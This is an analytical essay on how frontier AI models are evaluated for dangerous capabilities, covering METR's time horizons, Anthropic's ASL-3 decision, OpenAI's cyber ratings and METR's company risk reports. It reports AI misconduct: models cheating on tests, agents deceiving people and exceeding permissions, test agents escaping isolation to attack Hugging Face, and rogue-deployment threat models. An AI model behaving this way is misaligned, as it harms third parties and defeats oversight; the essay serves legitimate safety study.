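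By May, METR's scale could barely measure the most capable models. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. METR now warns on its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. In June, METR couldn't produce an estimate it trusted for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated.

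METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff did not consider any of the resulting evaluations useful.

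### What a time horizon says about danger

METR wrote in 2024 that human time was not a great measure of risk. At level 3 of its original scale, an agent could earn the same credit for working out an unknown mathematical function as for building a convincing phishing site.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how human time relates to difficulty. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Horizon estimates that allowed for this also predicted held-out results better. A developer's tenfold margin is thus much thinner at 3 minutes than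 at 30.

One of the method's main authors at METR (2026) reported in a note on its limits that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. A model with a ten-hour software horizon might therefore manage only 6 to 15 minutes of visual computer work. Even a model that writes excellent code could be far from able to carry out an attack that depends on such work.

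A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time on average, but its chance on any one task of that length can be far from even. When METR looked at tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Unlimited retries would therefore help an attacker only on the mixed third. Someone whose plan fails at the first mistake needs to know the 99% horizon, but METR would need about 300 very different tasks of each length to measure it.

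The scale measures a task by how long it would take a skilled newcomer. In one comparison by Kwa and colleagues, a software maintainer fixed a fault in 5 minutes, while a contractor who had never seen the code took 81. A model with an 80-minute horizon might therefore save the maintainer very little time. For an attacker breaking into an unfamiliar network, the newcomer's time is probably the better measure.

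Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's chart exaggerates what models can do in real work. He points to OpenAI's internal data, where the length of real research tasks that models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart implied. This is good evidence against using the time horizon to predict how soon AI will automate research, where much of the work is hard to check. It gives less reason to expect slow progress in hacking, because an agent can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, and METR found the fastest progress on checkable tasks.

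A few researchers have asked experts to link scores to particular dangers. Kwa and colleagues mention a study in which cybersecurity specialists related Cybench scores to the ability to develop malware without human help. Unlike a general time horizon, this kind of estimate concerns a particular harm, but it depends on the experts' opinion.

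## What developers did when tests could no longer rule out danger

Developers relied mostly on rule-out evaluations. These tests are easier than the dangerous tasks they stand in for, so models pass them before anyone knows whether the models are dangerous. For example, an agent that always repairs a server may still be unable to earn money or hide.

Once most new models pass a dangerous-capability test, the test is saturated, and a pass is weak evidence about whether a model is dangerous. Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous and 99% of those pass. If only 5% of harmless models pass, a pass raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 69%. If 90% of harmless models pass, it raises the chance only to 11%. A failure would still be reassuring, but few models now fail.

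Two tests could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities by the time Anthropic published its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. One was a METR task in which the agent writes an efficient program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file. If fewer than 20% of a model's attempts succeeded, Anthropic had taken that to rule out the ability to do software work that takes people two to eight hours. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29, so Anthropic stopped treating the task as valid for ruling anything out. Yet both models solved well under half of 42 harder software problems, so they had not clearly shown the ability either. The other test was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), on which even the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, beat the experts' average of 22.1%.

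A developer in this position has four options:

- Build a harder test. This takes time, and nobody may know what score would be worrying. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote questions about creative biological engineering, but when Anthropic used them there was no human baseline.
- Run a trial with people. Such trials are slow and rare. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic with one among seven developers. It listed none for OpenAI, whose trial with GPT-4 was by then a year and a half old.
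- Ask experts to judge. This is quicker, but the experts have only hours or days with the model and usually no fixed pass mark.
- Add the safeguards without settling the question.

Anthropic did all four with Claude Opus 4.

### The Claude Opus 4 decision

Anthropic's level 3 safeguards, known as ASL-3, are for a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. By 2025 Anthropic's policy also required these safeguards for any model that the company had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below that threshold.

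Its staff tested several versions of each model from different points in training, some of them without safety training, and reported the highest score that any version achieved. A second internal team criticised the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then made the decision. These were the main biology tests:

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Claude Opus 4 |
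|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | The experts' average, 22.1% | Above it |
| Two long virology tasks for an agent | Below 50% rules the danger out, above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench, a set of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Human level or better on three |
| 33 questions about biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on more than 80% | Better than experts on 17 |
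| Designing DNA that evades the checks of companies that make it to order | A workable design that evades several checks | Workable designs or evasion, never both |
| Uplift trial | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable, 5 times adds significant risk | 2.53 times |

In the uplift trial, groups of 8 to 10 novices, hired through two contracting firms, had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25% (± 13), the Sonnet 4 group 42% (± 11) and the Opus 4 group 63% (± 13), but every participant made critical errors.

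The result for Opus 4 was 2.53 times, below the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable. Under this test, the company could have declared the danger ruled out, but it decided that the result was too close to do so. That was sensible given the size of the groups. The true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3 at the far ends of the two error ranges.

The upper threshold had a worse problem, because it required an impossible score. *Claude 4 You*, a post on LessWrong, points out that five times the control group's 25% is 125%. Anthropic's alternative threshold was a raw uplift of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, it was also impossible to reach, because it required a score of 105%. In a reply quoted in the post, someone apparently at Anthropic concedes that the metric is "a bit weird in the way it caps out" and adds that the company measures uplift in several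 ways. With a control group this good, the trial could have helped to rule out the danger but could not have confirmed it.

The virology tasks were also inconclusive. Opus 4 scored 83%, above the rule-in threshold, but that was its best of five attempts, and Anthropic said only that the scores increased its concern. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, in the middle range where Anthropic's rule called for further evaluation. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under the older safeguards because the model had improved only modestly on its predecessor. Deloitte's biosecurity staff, who questioned the models for three days, found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

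Anthropic concluded that it could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 had reached the ASL-3 threshold, so it applied ASL-3 safeguards as a "precautionary, provisional action". Jared Kaplan told TIME he was unsure whether the company could rule out that the model would help a novice terrorist (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg asked how Anthropic had reached this conclusion. Part of the answer is that Anthropic had planned the safeguards before it had the test results for Opus 4, which supported the decision more than they caused it. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after releasing Sonnet 3.7 that its next most advanced model would get stronger protections, even if nobody had yet shown that they were necessary. It wanted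 the protections working before they were needed, and it expected to learn from running them.

Anthropic also had to rule out ASL-4, which concerns substantial help to a state weapons programme with moderate resources. Its evidence for this was weaker. One outside expert spent two days with the model. The model scored clearly below the rule-out threshold on four of six computational biology tasks. It scored 45% on SecureBio's creative biology questions, compared with 41% for Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic took the small gap as weak evidence against a large jump in ability. But SecureBio expected human experts to score only about 10%. Anthropic warned that comparing each model with the previous one could hide a gradual crossing of the threshold.

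### What the ASL-3 safeguards added

The new protections were meant to stop people from stealing the model or using it to get help with weapons. To prevent weapons help, Anthropic added classifiers, language models trained to read each prompt and answer as it appears and block a narrow range of harmful biological information. To train them, the company described prohibited, borderline and clearly permitted uses, and had a model write examples of each.

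Anthropic mainly targeted universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past the safeguards on many different questions. It reasoned that someone building a weapon needs long, repeated help, so blocking a single fact, such as the formula for sarin, would achieve little. It offered rewards to outsiders who reported universal jailbreaks, ran slower, more accurate monitors over past conversations, and planned to train the classifiers against each new attack within days or weeks. Vetted organisations doing legitimate biology could apply for exemptions.

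Anthropic combined more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to authorise access to the weights. The most unusual one limits how fast data can leave the computers that store the weights. Because the weights are very large, a slow connection gives staff time to notice a theft. At ten megabytes a second, for example, copying a terabyte of weights would take about 28 hours. The company aimed these controls mainly at sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers.

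The classifiers used a moderate amount of extra computing power and blocked some legitimate questions. They covered only biological weapons at first, so jailbreaks that outsiders demonstrated with chemistry questions were out of scope, as *Claude 4 You* notes. Anthropic's testers and bounty hunters also found a few jailbreaks that might work, which the company said it knew how to fix. Anthropic kept the right to remove the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

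### Precaution at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. OpenAI rated it "High" in biology and chemistry, its rating for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. But its earlier models had been close to the threshold, and it argued that several small gains could together push a model over it.

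OpenAI's results show why models needed to be compared with human performance and not only with their predecessors. On a set of virology troubleshooting questions, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models, but every model tested, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40%. On questions about unwritten laboratory knowledge, all the models beat 80% of the biologists with doctorates but fell short of the experts' consensus answers. On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, none scored as high as the median expert.

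SecureBio found that the agent did about as well as OpenAI's o3 except on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. It answered four of ten such questions correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Partway through the testing, the agent's behaviour apparently changed, so the evaluators had no fixed version of the product to measure. It began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of searching at length, and on two other sets of questions it scored below o3.

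Seven experts then spent three to five hours each with a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. They thought it could substantially help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They were more doubtful that it could help less experienced people, since it still gave wrong details that could waste months and thousands of dollars. OpenAI added safeguards much like Anthropic's. According to Fortune (2025), these included training the agent to refuse dangerous prompts and sending suspicious requests to experts for review.

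*Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and presented this as a model for other developers. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review, objected that OpenAI's security standard for High models was too vague for outsiders to tell whether the company met it. A precautionary rating protects people only if the safeguards that follow are good, and outsiders knew less about the safeguards than about the tests.

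In August 2025, OpenAI gave its GPT-5 reasoning model the same rating in almost the same words. In November, it judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below High in cybersecurity but expected its models to cross that threshold soon. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* again explains that the company had no definitive evidence of the capability but could not rule it out.

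OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dropped this qualification when he wrote on X that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). The safeguards are the same either way, but the public claims are very different. If companies blur the two claims, readers will find it hard to tell whether a capability was measured or simply could not be ruled out.

Google DeepMind takes a similar precaution with its early-warning tests, which are meant to trigger before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. The company must respond once a test triggers, even if it has not yet determined whether it can rule out the danger. Its 2024 framework allowed it to respond with more precise tests, but if those were saturated or ambiguous, it would face the same question that Anthropic could not answer about Opus 4.

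### GPT-6 Astra and a capability that OpenAI could demonstrate

OpenAI began with the same wording for its next cyber threshold, Critical. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold.

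The definition had loosened since 2023, when one way to qualify was to develop working attacks on unknown flaws in all software projects. By 2026, it was enough to develop such attacks on many well-protected critical systems without human help.

Astra scored 100% on the first test OpenAI used, ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a replacement from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

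Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The model combined previously unknown flaws into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file. It also found a way to give an ordinary user's account full control of the operating system.

Here OpenAI had positive evidence of a dangerous capability. An evaluator can safely attack a real browser on her own machine, and a working attack is hard to dismiss, but she can't safely run a similar test with a pandemic virus. OpenAI moved from uncertainty to a definite rating in 25 days, whereas Anthropic had still not settled the biology question nine months after releasing Opus 4. Outsiders have to take most of the account on trust, though OpenAI was reporting the two V8 flaws to the software's maintainers, who can check that they are real.

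Under OpenAI's framework, the rating required stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. The company delayed parts of Astra's training and release for several weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites as reasons both the tests and an incident in which the company's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation. Astra was not involved. After the incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back a larger run until 28 August.

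OpenAI then judged the safeguards good enough for release, but at first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had other safeguards for requests the model did not refuse. In simulated tests with tempting targets outside the assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them 56% of the time and Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but a model that recognises such a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

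### Surveys and usage in place of tests

Anthropic began asking its own staff about its models' ability to do AI research. In 2025, its ASL-4 threshold for autonomy was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic reasoned that a good set of representative research tasks might cost more and reveal less than observing how much the model helped its researchers.

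Four Anthropic technical staff each spent over two hours trying Claude Opus 4 on their own research. Anthropic would rule out that the model had reached the threshold if fewer than half of them thought it could replace a junior machine-learning researcher and their median estimate of the productivity gain was below threefold. None of the four thought it could replace one, but the system card does not give the median estimate.

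The survey's four respondents were too few to give a precise estimate, and they work for the company that wants to release the model. Their answers were still useful as a check on a puzzling result from an automated test. On a set of research tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.355, below the older Sonnet 3.7's 0.440, perhaps because Anthropic had tuned the prompts for the older model. The low score alone could have reflected poor elicitation, but the staff had tried to get useful work out of the new model and had also found it well short of a researcher.

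Evidence of this kind mattered more in 2026, when METR's tasks had become too short to measure the strongest models. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1, the lower of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. The company also found no sustained doubling in the speed of its research. OpenAI had data on the length of the real research tasks its models completed.

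A measure of a company's own research speed has no maximum score, and a model can't do well on it by reciting memorised answers. But the company has to estimate how fast the work would have gone without the model, and only the company has the data. It also gets a result only after staff have used the model for some time, so a measured speed-up confirms a danger that a good test would have predicted. No equivalent measure exists for biological weapons, because no company has staff who develop them.

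Developers can also make a longer argument from many kinds of evidence. In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) tried out the kind of argument it expected to need for models that crossed its ASL-4 threshold for AI research. Opus 4 had not crossed it, so no decision depended on the report.

### Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The third version, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge.

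Anthropic announced the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), writing that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it because, it wrote, the science of model evaluation "isn't well-developed enough to provide dispositive answers".

Anthropic gave biology as its example of this "zone of ambiguity". Models now passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't a strong argument that the risk was high either. Active Site's 2025 laboratory trial gave an ambiguous result, and more powerful models were available before the trial ended.

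This undermined one of the policy's original purposes. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It had responded to its own uncertainty by adding safeguards, but that uncertainty was a weak argument for asking others to add them. Governments had also moved slowly, and American policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

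The third problem was cost. Anthropic had been able to afford the ASL-3 safeguards by itself, but it thought those for higher levels might be impossible for one company. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but decided this would defeat the purpose.

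The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic sets out its plans in a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, and it promises to grade itself on the roadmap's goals, though they are not binding. Every three to six months it will also publish a Risk Report, which relates a model's capabilities to the ways the model could cause harm and the safeguards in place. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances.

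Holden Karnofsky, who had made the general case for if-then commitments in 2024, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but argued that the policy had always allowed revision and had specifically stated that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

That is a fair point about the text, but it implies that the pledge was worth less than it seemed. The agreement he had hoped for in 2024 depended on both sides trusting the tests. By 2026 the tests were raising concerns without settling whether the danger was real, and the company decided that it could not accept what some of the commitments might require.

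### Where precaution works and where it fails

The case for precaution is strongest when a safeguard costs little compared with the harm it could prevent. Suppose a safeguard costs *c*, and without it a dangerous model would cause an expected loss of *L*. The safeguard is worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous is above *c*/*L*. If that ratio is 0.1%, a sceptic who puts the chance at 1% and a pessimist who puts it at 50% should both want the safeguard, even without a better test. ASL-3 was roughly in this position. Anthropic called the costs reasonable, the classifiers affected few users, and the alternative was to release a possibly dangerous model without them while waiting for a trial that might take a year.

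If the next safeguard is to stop training, the ratio might be 20%, and the sceptic and the pessimist will disagree completely. Knowing that a danger can't be ruled out doesn't help them, because that is true whether its probability is 1% or 50%. A developer that stopped whenever it couldn't rule out a danger might never start again, since saturated tests can't rule out danger in its next model either, but one that never stopped without proof of danger would be ignoring the reason it had taken precautions. To decide, a developer needs an estimate of the probability, which existing tests don't provide.

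Adding safeguards as a precaution may also weaken a company's incentive to find out whether its model is dangerous. Once the safeguards are running, the most a company can gain from paying for a large trial is permission to remove them, and it may find that it needs more. Waiting costs less, particularly when a stronger model will soon make the question irrelevant. Anthropic promised to keep evaluating Opus 4, but in February 2026 it still reported uncertainty.

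There is also evidence against this worry. Anthropic supported the Active Site trial after it had turned on ASL-3, and OpenAI kept testing Astra after it had begun to treat the model as possibly Critical. Developers still need to know whether a model has reached the next level, where the safeguards cost more. But this gives them an incentive to show that the model is still some way below that level, and Anthropic's evidence for this in 2025 included two days with one expert and a set of questions with no human baseline.

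## Deciding whether to test the model, the system or the developer

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each new model and then decided on safeguards for it. Some researchers object that a model's danger depends largely on who uses it, with what tools and in what setting, so testing the model alone is testing the wrong thing.

Two years before their call for an evaluation science, Weidinger and colleagues proposed three layers of testing in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). Capability evaluation covers the model and its outputs in isolation. Human interaction evaluation covers what happens when people use the system, and systemic impact evaluation covers its effects on society, the economy and the environment. For misinformation, an evaluator might measure how often a model makes false statements, then whether its users believe them, then whether wide use changes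 how much people trust the news. The results can conflict, since a model that makes many errors may do little damage if its users check the answers, while a more accurate one may do more because its users have stopped checking.

According to the summary of the framework in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), capability tests give early signs of harm but are not sufficient evidence of it. The later count by Weidinger and colleagues showed that few evaluators went beyond these tests.

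### One email, two senders

In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more pointed argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They focused mainly on misuse, with phishing as one example.

Suppose someone asks a model to write a short email telling Dana that her figures are missing from the roof budget, which is due at five, and asking her to add them at the link below. The email is office work if the link leads to the shared budget and phishing if it leads to a fake login page. The text is the same either way, and the model isn't shown the page behind the link.

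A model that can't distinguish a request for a phishing email from a request for an ordinary office email will refuse both equally often. To stop 90% of the phishing emails, it would also have to refuse 90% of the office ones. More testing or training can't solve this, because the model doesn't receive the information that distinguishes the two requests. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore wanted most defences to be where the attack arrives, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

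They found the same pattern in disinformation. Research they cite found that true but misleading posts on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise a news story accurately for someone who then added a misleading caption.

Their biology example is weaker, because a safeguard can be worth having even if it isn't certain to work. They argued that most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about ordinary biology, so a model could be certain not to help only if it refused to help with any bioengineering. A year later, though, Anthropic's classifiers blocked a narrow range of harmful biological questions while affecting few legitimate users.

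Narayanan and Kapoor supported testing capabilities. They thought any model can be misused, and wanted red teams to find out what new things attackers could do with the latest models. If an agent could carry out a whole attack, from studying a victim's social media profiles to hiding the traces, defenders would need to know early. They also wanted evaluators to measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with older models and other tools.

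Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that developers would do this work well. A developer that builds the strongest possible attack program may discover a danger it can't fix and then have to release the model knowing about it, so it is better off not finding out. Outside testers have less reason to avoid finding such dangers, though Narayanan and Kapoor noted that a few effective altruism organisations had funded the groups behind much of the early evidence on biological risk.

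*Under the radar?* (2024), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reached a similar view after interviews with 16 experts from AI companies, testing firms, universities and civil society. It concluded that nobody can test a model's safety "in a vacuum" and that evaluations have to work alongside incident reports and monitoring after release. Interviewees said that test results did not always change what companies released. The institute considered evaluations most useful for exploring risks, less useful for investigating a particular model, and least ready for deciding whether a model may go on sale. According to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026), the institute still found in May 2026 that societal effects were hard to measure and that many organisations were assessing themselves.

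### Where the argument stops

The argument about context works best for dangers that need only common skills. Any chatbot can write a polite email, so a test of email writing won't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. The danger depends on how many people use chatbots for fraud and how good the scanners are. The same is true of cheating on homework and many ordinary crimes.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works much less well when the necessary skill is rare and the harm could be enormous. If a model can't help design a new pathogen, no user can get that help from it, whatever their intentions. The argument also doesn't fit agents that act on their own. Someone who asks for a phishing email can hide the malicious link from the model, but an agent that breaks into a server has to see at least part of what it is attacking. Narayanan and Kapoor thought their argument applied less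 strongly to accidents and to models that exploit their scoring. They accepted exceptions even for misuse, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Stolen weights are the clearest case for testing the model. A thief gets the model's capability without the developer's monitors, classifiers and account bans, and can train away its refusals. Email scanners would still protect recipients from malicious emails he writes with the model, but no comparable filter exists for a biological virus.

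The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that fine-tuning can override safety features, which supports this reply. That is a good reason both to distrust tests of whether a model refuses and to find out what the model can do once it no longer refuses.

A model can contribute to a catastrophe only if it has the necessary capability and other things also go wrong, so the chance of such a catastrophe can't be higher than the chance that the model has the capability. If there is a 1% chance that a model can supply the missing step in making a weapon, there is at most a 1% chance, in any setting, that it will supply that step to someone who uses it. If the chance of capability is 90%, the limit is 90%, which is too high to be useful, so the evaluator has to ask who can reach the model, what safeguards they would meet and what else they would need.

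*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) treats total inability to cause a catastrophe as one of four kinds of argument for safety. A developer can't make this argument without testing the model itself, so model-level tests remain necessary for the worst dangers, though the argument is only as reliable as the test. As models began to succeed at tasks meant to rule out dangerous capabilities, developers could no longer rely on inability alone in those cases, and the system around the model became more important.

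### METR's assessment of four companies

METR was also looking beyond tests of individual models. In 2024 it ran out of time to find the limits of o1-preview, and in January 2025 it wrote that testing before deployment was not enough by itself to manage risk. Such a test comes too late if a company's own staff have already been using the model for months.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed companies instead of a model due for release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they monitored AI and how fast their models were improving. METR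 wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about all four.

METR organised the evidence as a detective might:

- Means: what harmful actions could the agents take? On software projects where progress was cheap to check, they completed work that takes experts days or weeks. According to METR, they were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.
- Motive: would they attempt such actions? On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.
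- Opportunity: could an attempt succeed? The companies' monitoring caught many harmful actions but varied in quality.

METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running despite a determined effort to shut it down. It expected this reassurance to weaken substantially within months.

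Capability tests helped answer only the question of means. For motive, METR relied heavily on incidents, including some that companies reported privately, and gave little weight to propensity benchmarks or staged demonstrations of bad behaviour. Many of the incidents happened during real work, which partly avoids the problem of models recognising a test. But METR could use only incidents that someone had noticed, and it learned of the private ones only because companies chose to report them.

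### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, two months after the report came out, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks in an environment meant to be isolated. The agents got out, found an unauthorised way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted several days, and hundreds of agents eventually joined it, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

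A capability test of one agent could have shown that the model was good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, which would have been a useful warning to build a stronger enclosure. It would not have shown whether the enclosure was secure, whether the agent would attack a real company without being asked, or what hundreds of agents would do once they could exchange messages.

Running more agents is enough to raise the risk that one escapes. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out each time it runs. An evaluator who runs a single agent ten times has about a 1% chance of seeing an escape. If a company runs 1,000 such agents independently, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If the agents can share what they find, one agent's discovery may let all the others escape too.

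People disagree about what went wrong. OpenAI said its models had used misaligned strategies to solve difficult tasks, according to Business Standard's *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (2026). Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* found little evidence that the agents had acted of their own volition, but argued that such software could still do terrible damage. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argued that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, and mainly lacked the ambition to take over fully and the idea that humans were obstacles. These accounts differ about motive, which a capability test doesn't measure, but in all of them the enclosure also failed.

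Anthropic's own incidents fit the argument about context better. Its prompt for a hacking exercise wrongly said there was no internet access, and Claude treated the real systems it reached as part of the exercise. Commands that would have been correct in the practice network became a break-in on those systems, much as the same email can be office work or phishing depending on context. But missing context doesn't explain everything, since the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out that Claude carried on after its own reasoning had flagged a problem.

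In all these cases, the evaluation itself created the danger. Evaluators therefore have to assess their test environments as carefully as the model. In an initial check of its past evaluations that August, METR (2026) found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the attack and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. On the forum LessWrong, a reader complained that the investigators had no access to the model responsible for 95% of the activity, and that they had to analyse the records with an AI model that had taken part in some of the bad behaviour. Another reader replied that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more information when their original access was not enough. An investigation that depends on the company's permission may still be accurate, but the company can limit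 what it covers.

### A second exercise, mostly redacted

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers work with METR to produce public evidence on three subjects. The first is alignment, including whether a company's training might hide signs of worse behaviour. The second is control, meaning whether internal agents could get away with causing serious harm. The third is how much AI is speeding up AI research.

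METR studied Anthropic as a developer from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic supplied internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and METR conducted about 15 interviews with its staff. METR's report, published on 5 November, covers only Anthropic (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It thought AI assistance probably accounted for most of the increase. In informal polls, employees put their own productivity at around 12 times what it would have been without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), partly because a whole company does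 not speed up as much as its individual employees do.

Tests of released models could have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had barely changed apart from one jump, but the unreleased models made that much harder to believe.

Outsiders can do little to check the result. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. That danger is real, but it also gives a company a convenient reason to keep secrets. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they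 be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI soon published richer data on its own research and found only a small increase on a similar measure. Readers can't tell from the published evidence whether the two companies really differ or the measures aren't comparable.

### How independent the assessors are

Besides taking no payment from AI companies, METR refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It depends on the companies mainly for access, which they can grant on very different terms:

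| Arrangement | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Could not block the public report, but could redact its own non-public information or withdraw without anyone announcing it |
| METR's report on research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Could redact any non-public information |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Can't block publication, and can redact only narrow categories such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture |
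| Narrow reviews for Anthropic by groups such as SecureBio | Must approve the findings before publication |

Because companies had the right to withdraw silently, readers of the Frontier Risk Report know that four stayed to the end but can't tell whether a fifth joined and left when it disliked the findings. METR also acknowledged that the need for good relationships had affected its judgement. It had a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its conclusions. One reader commented that the evaluator depends on the relationship more than the company does.

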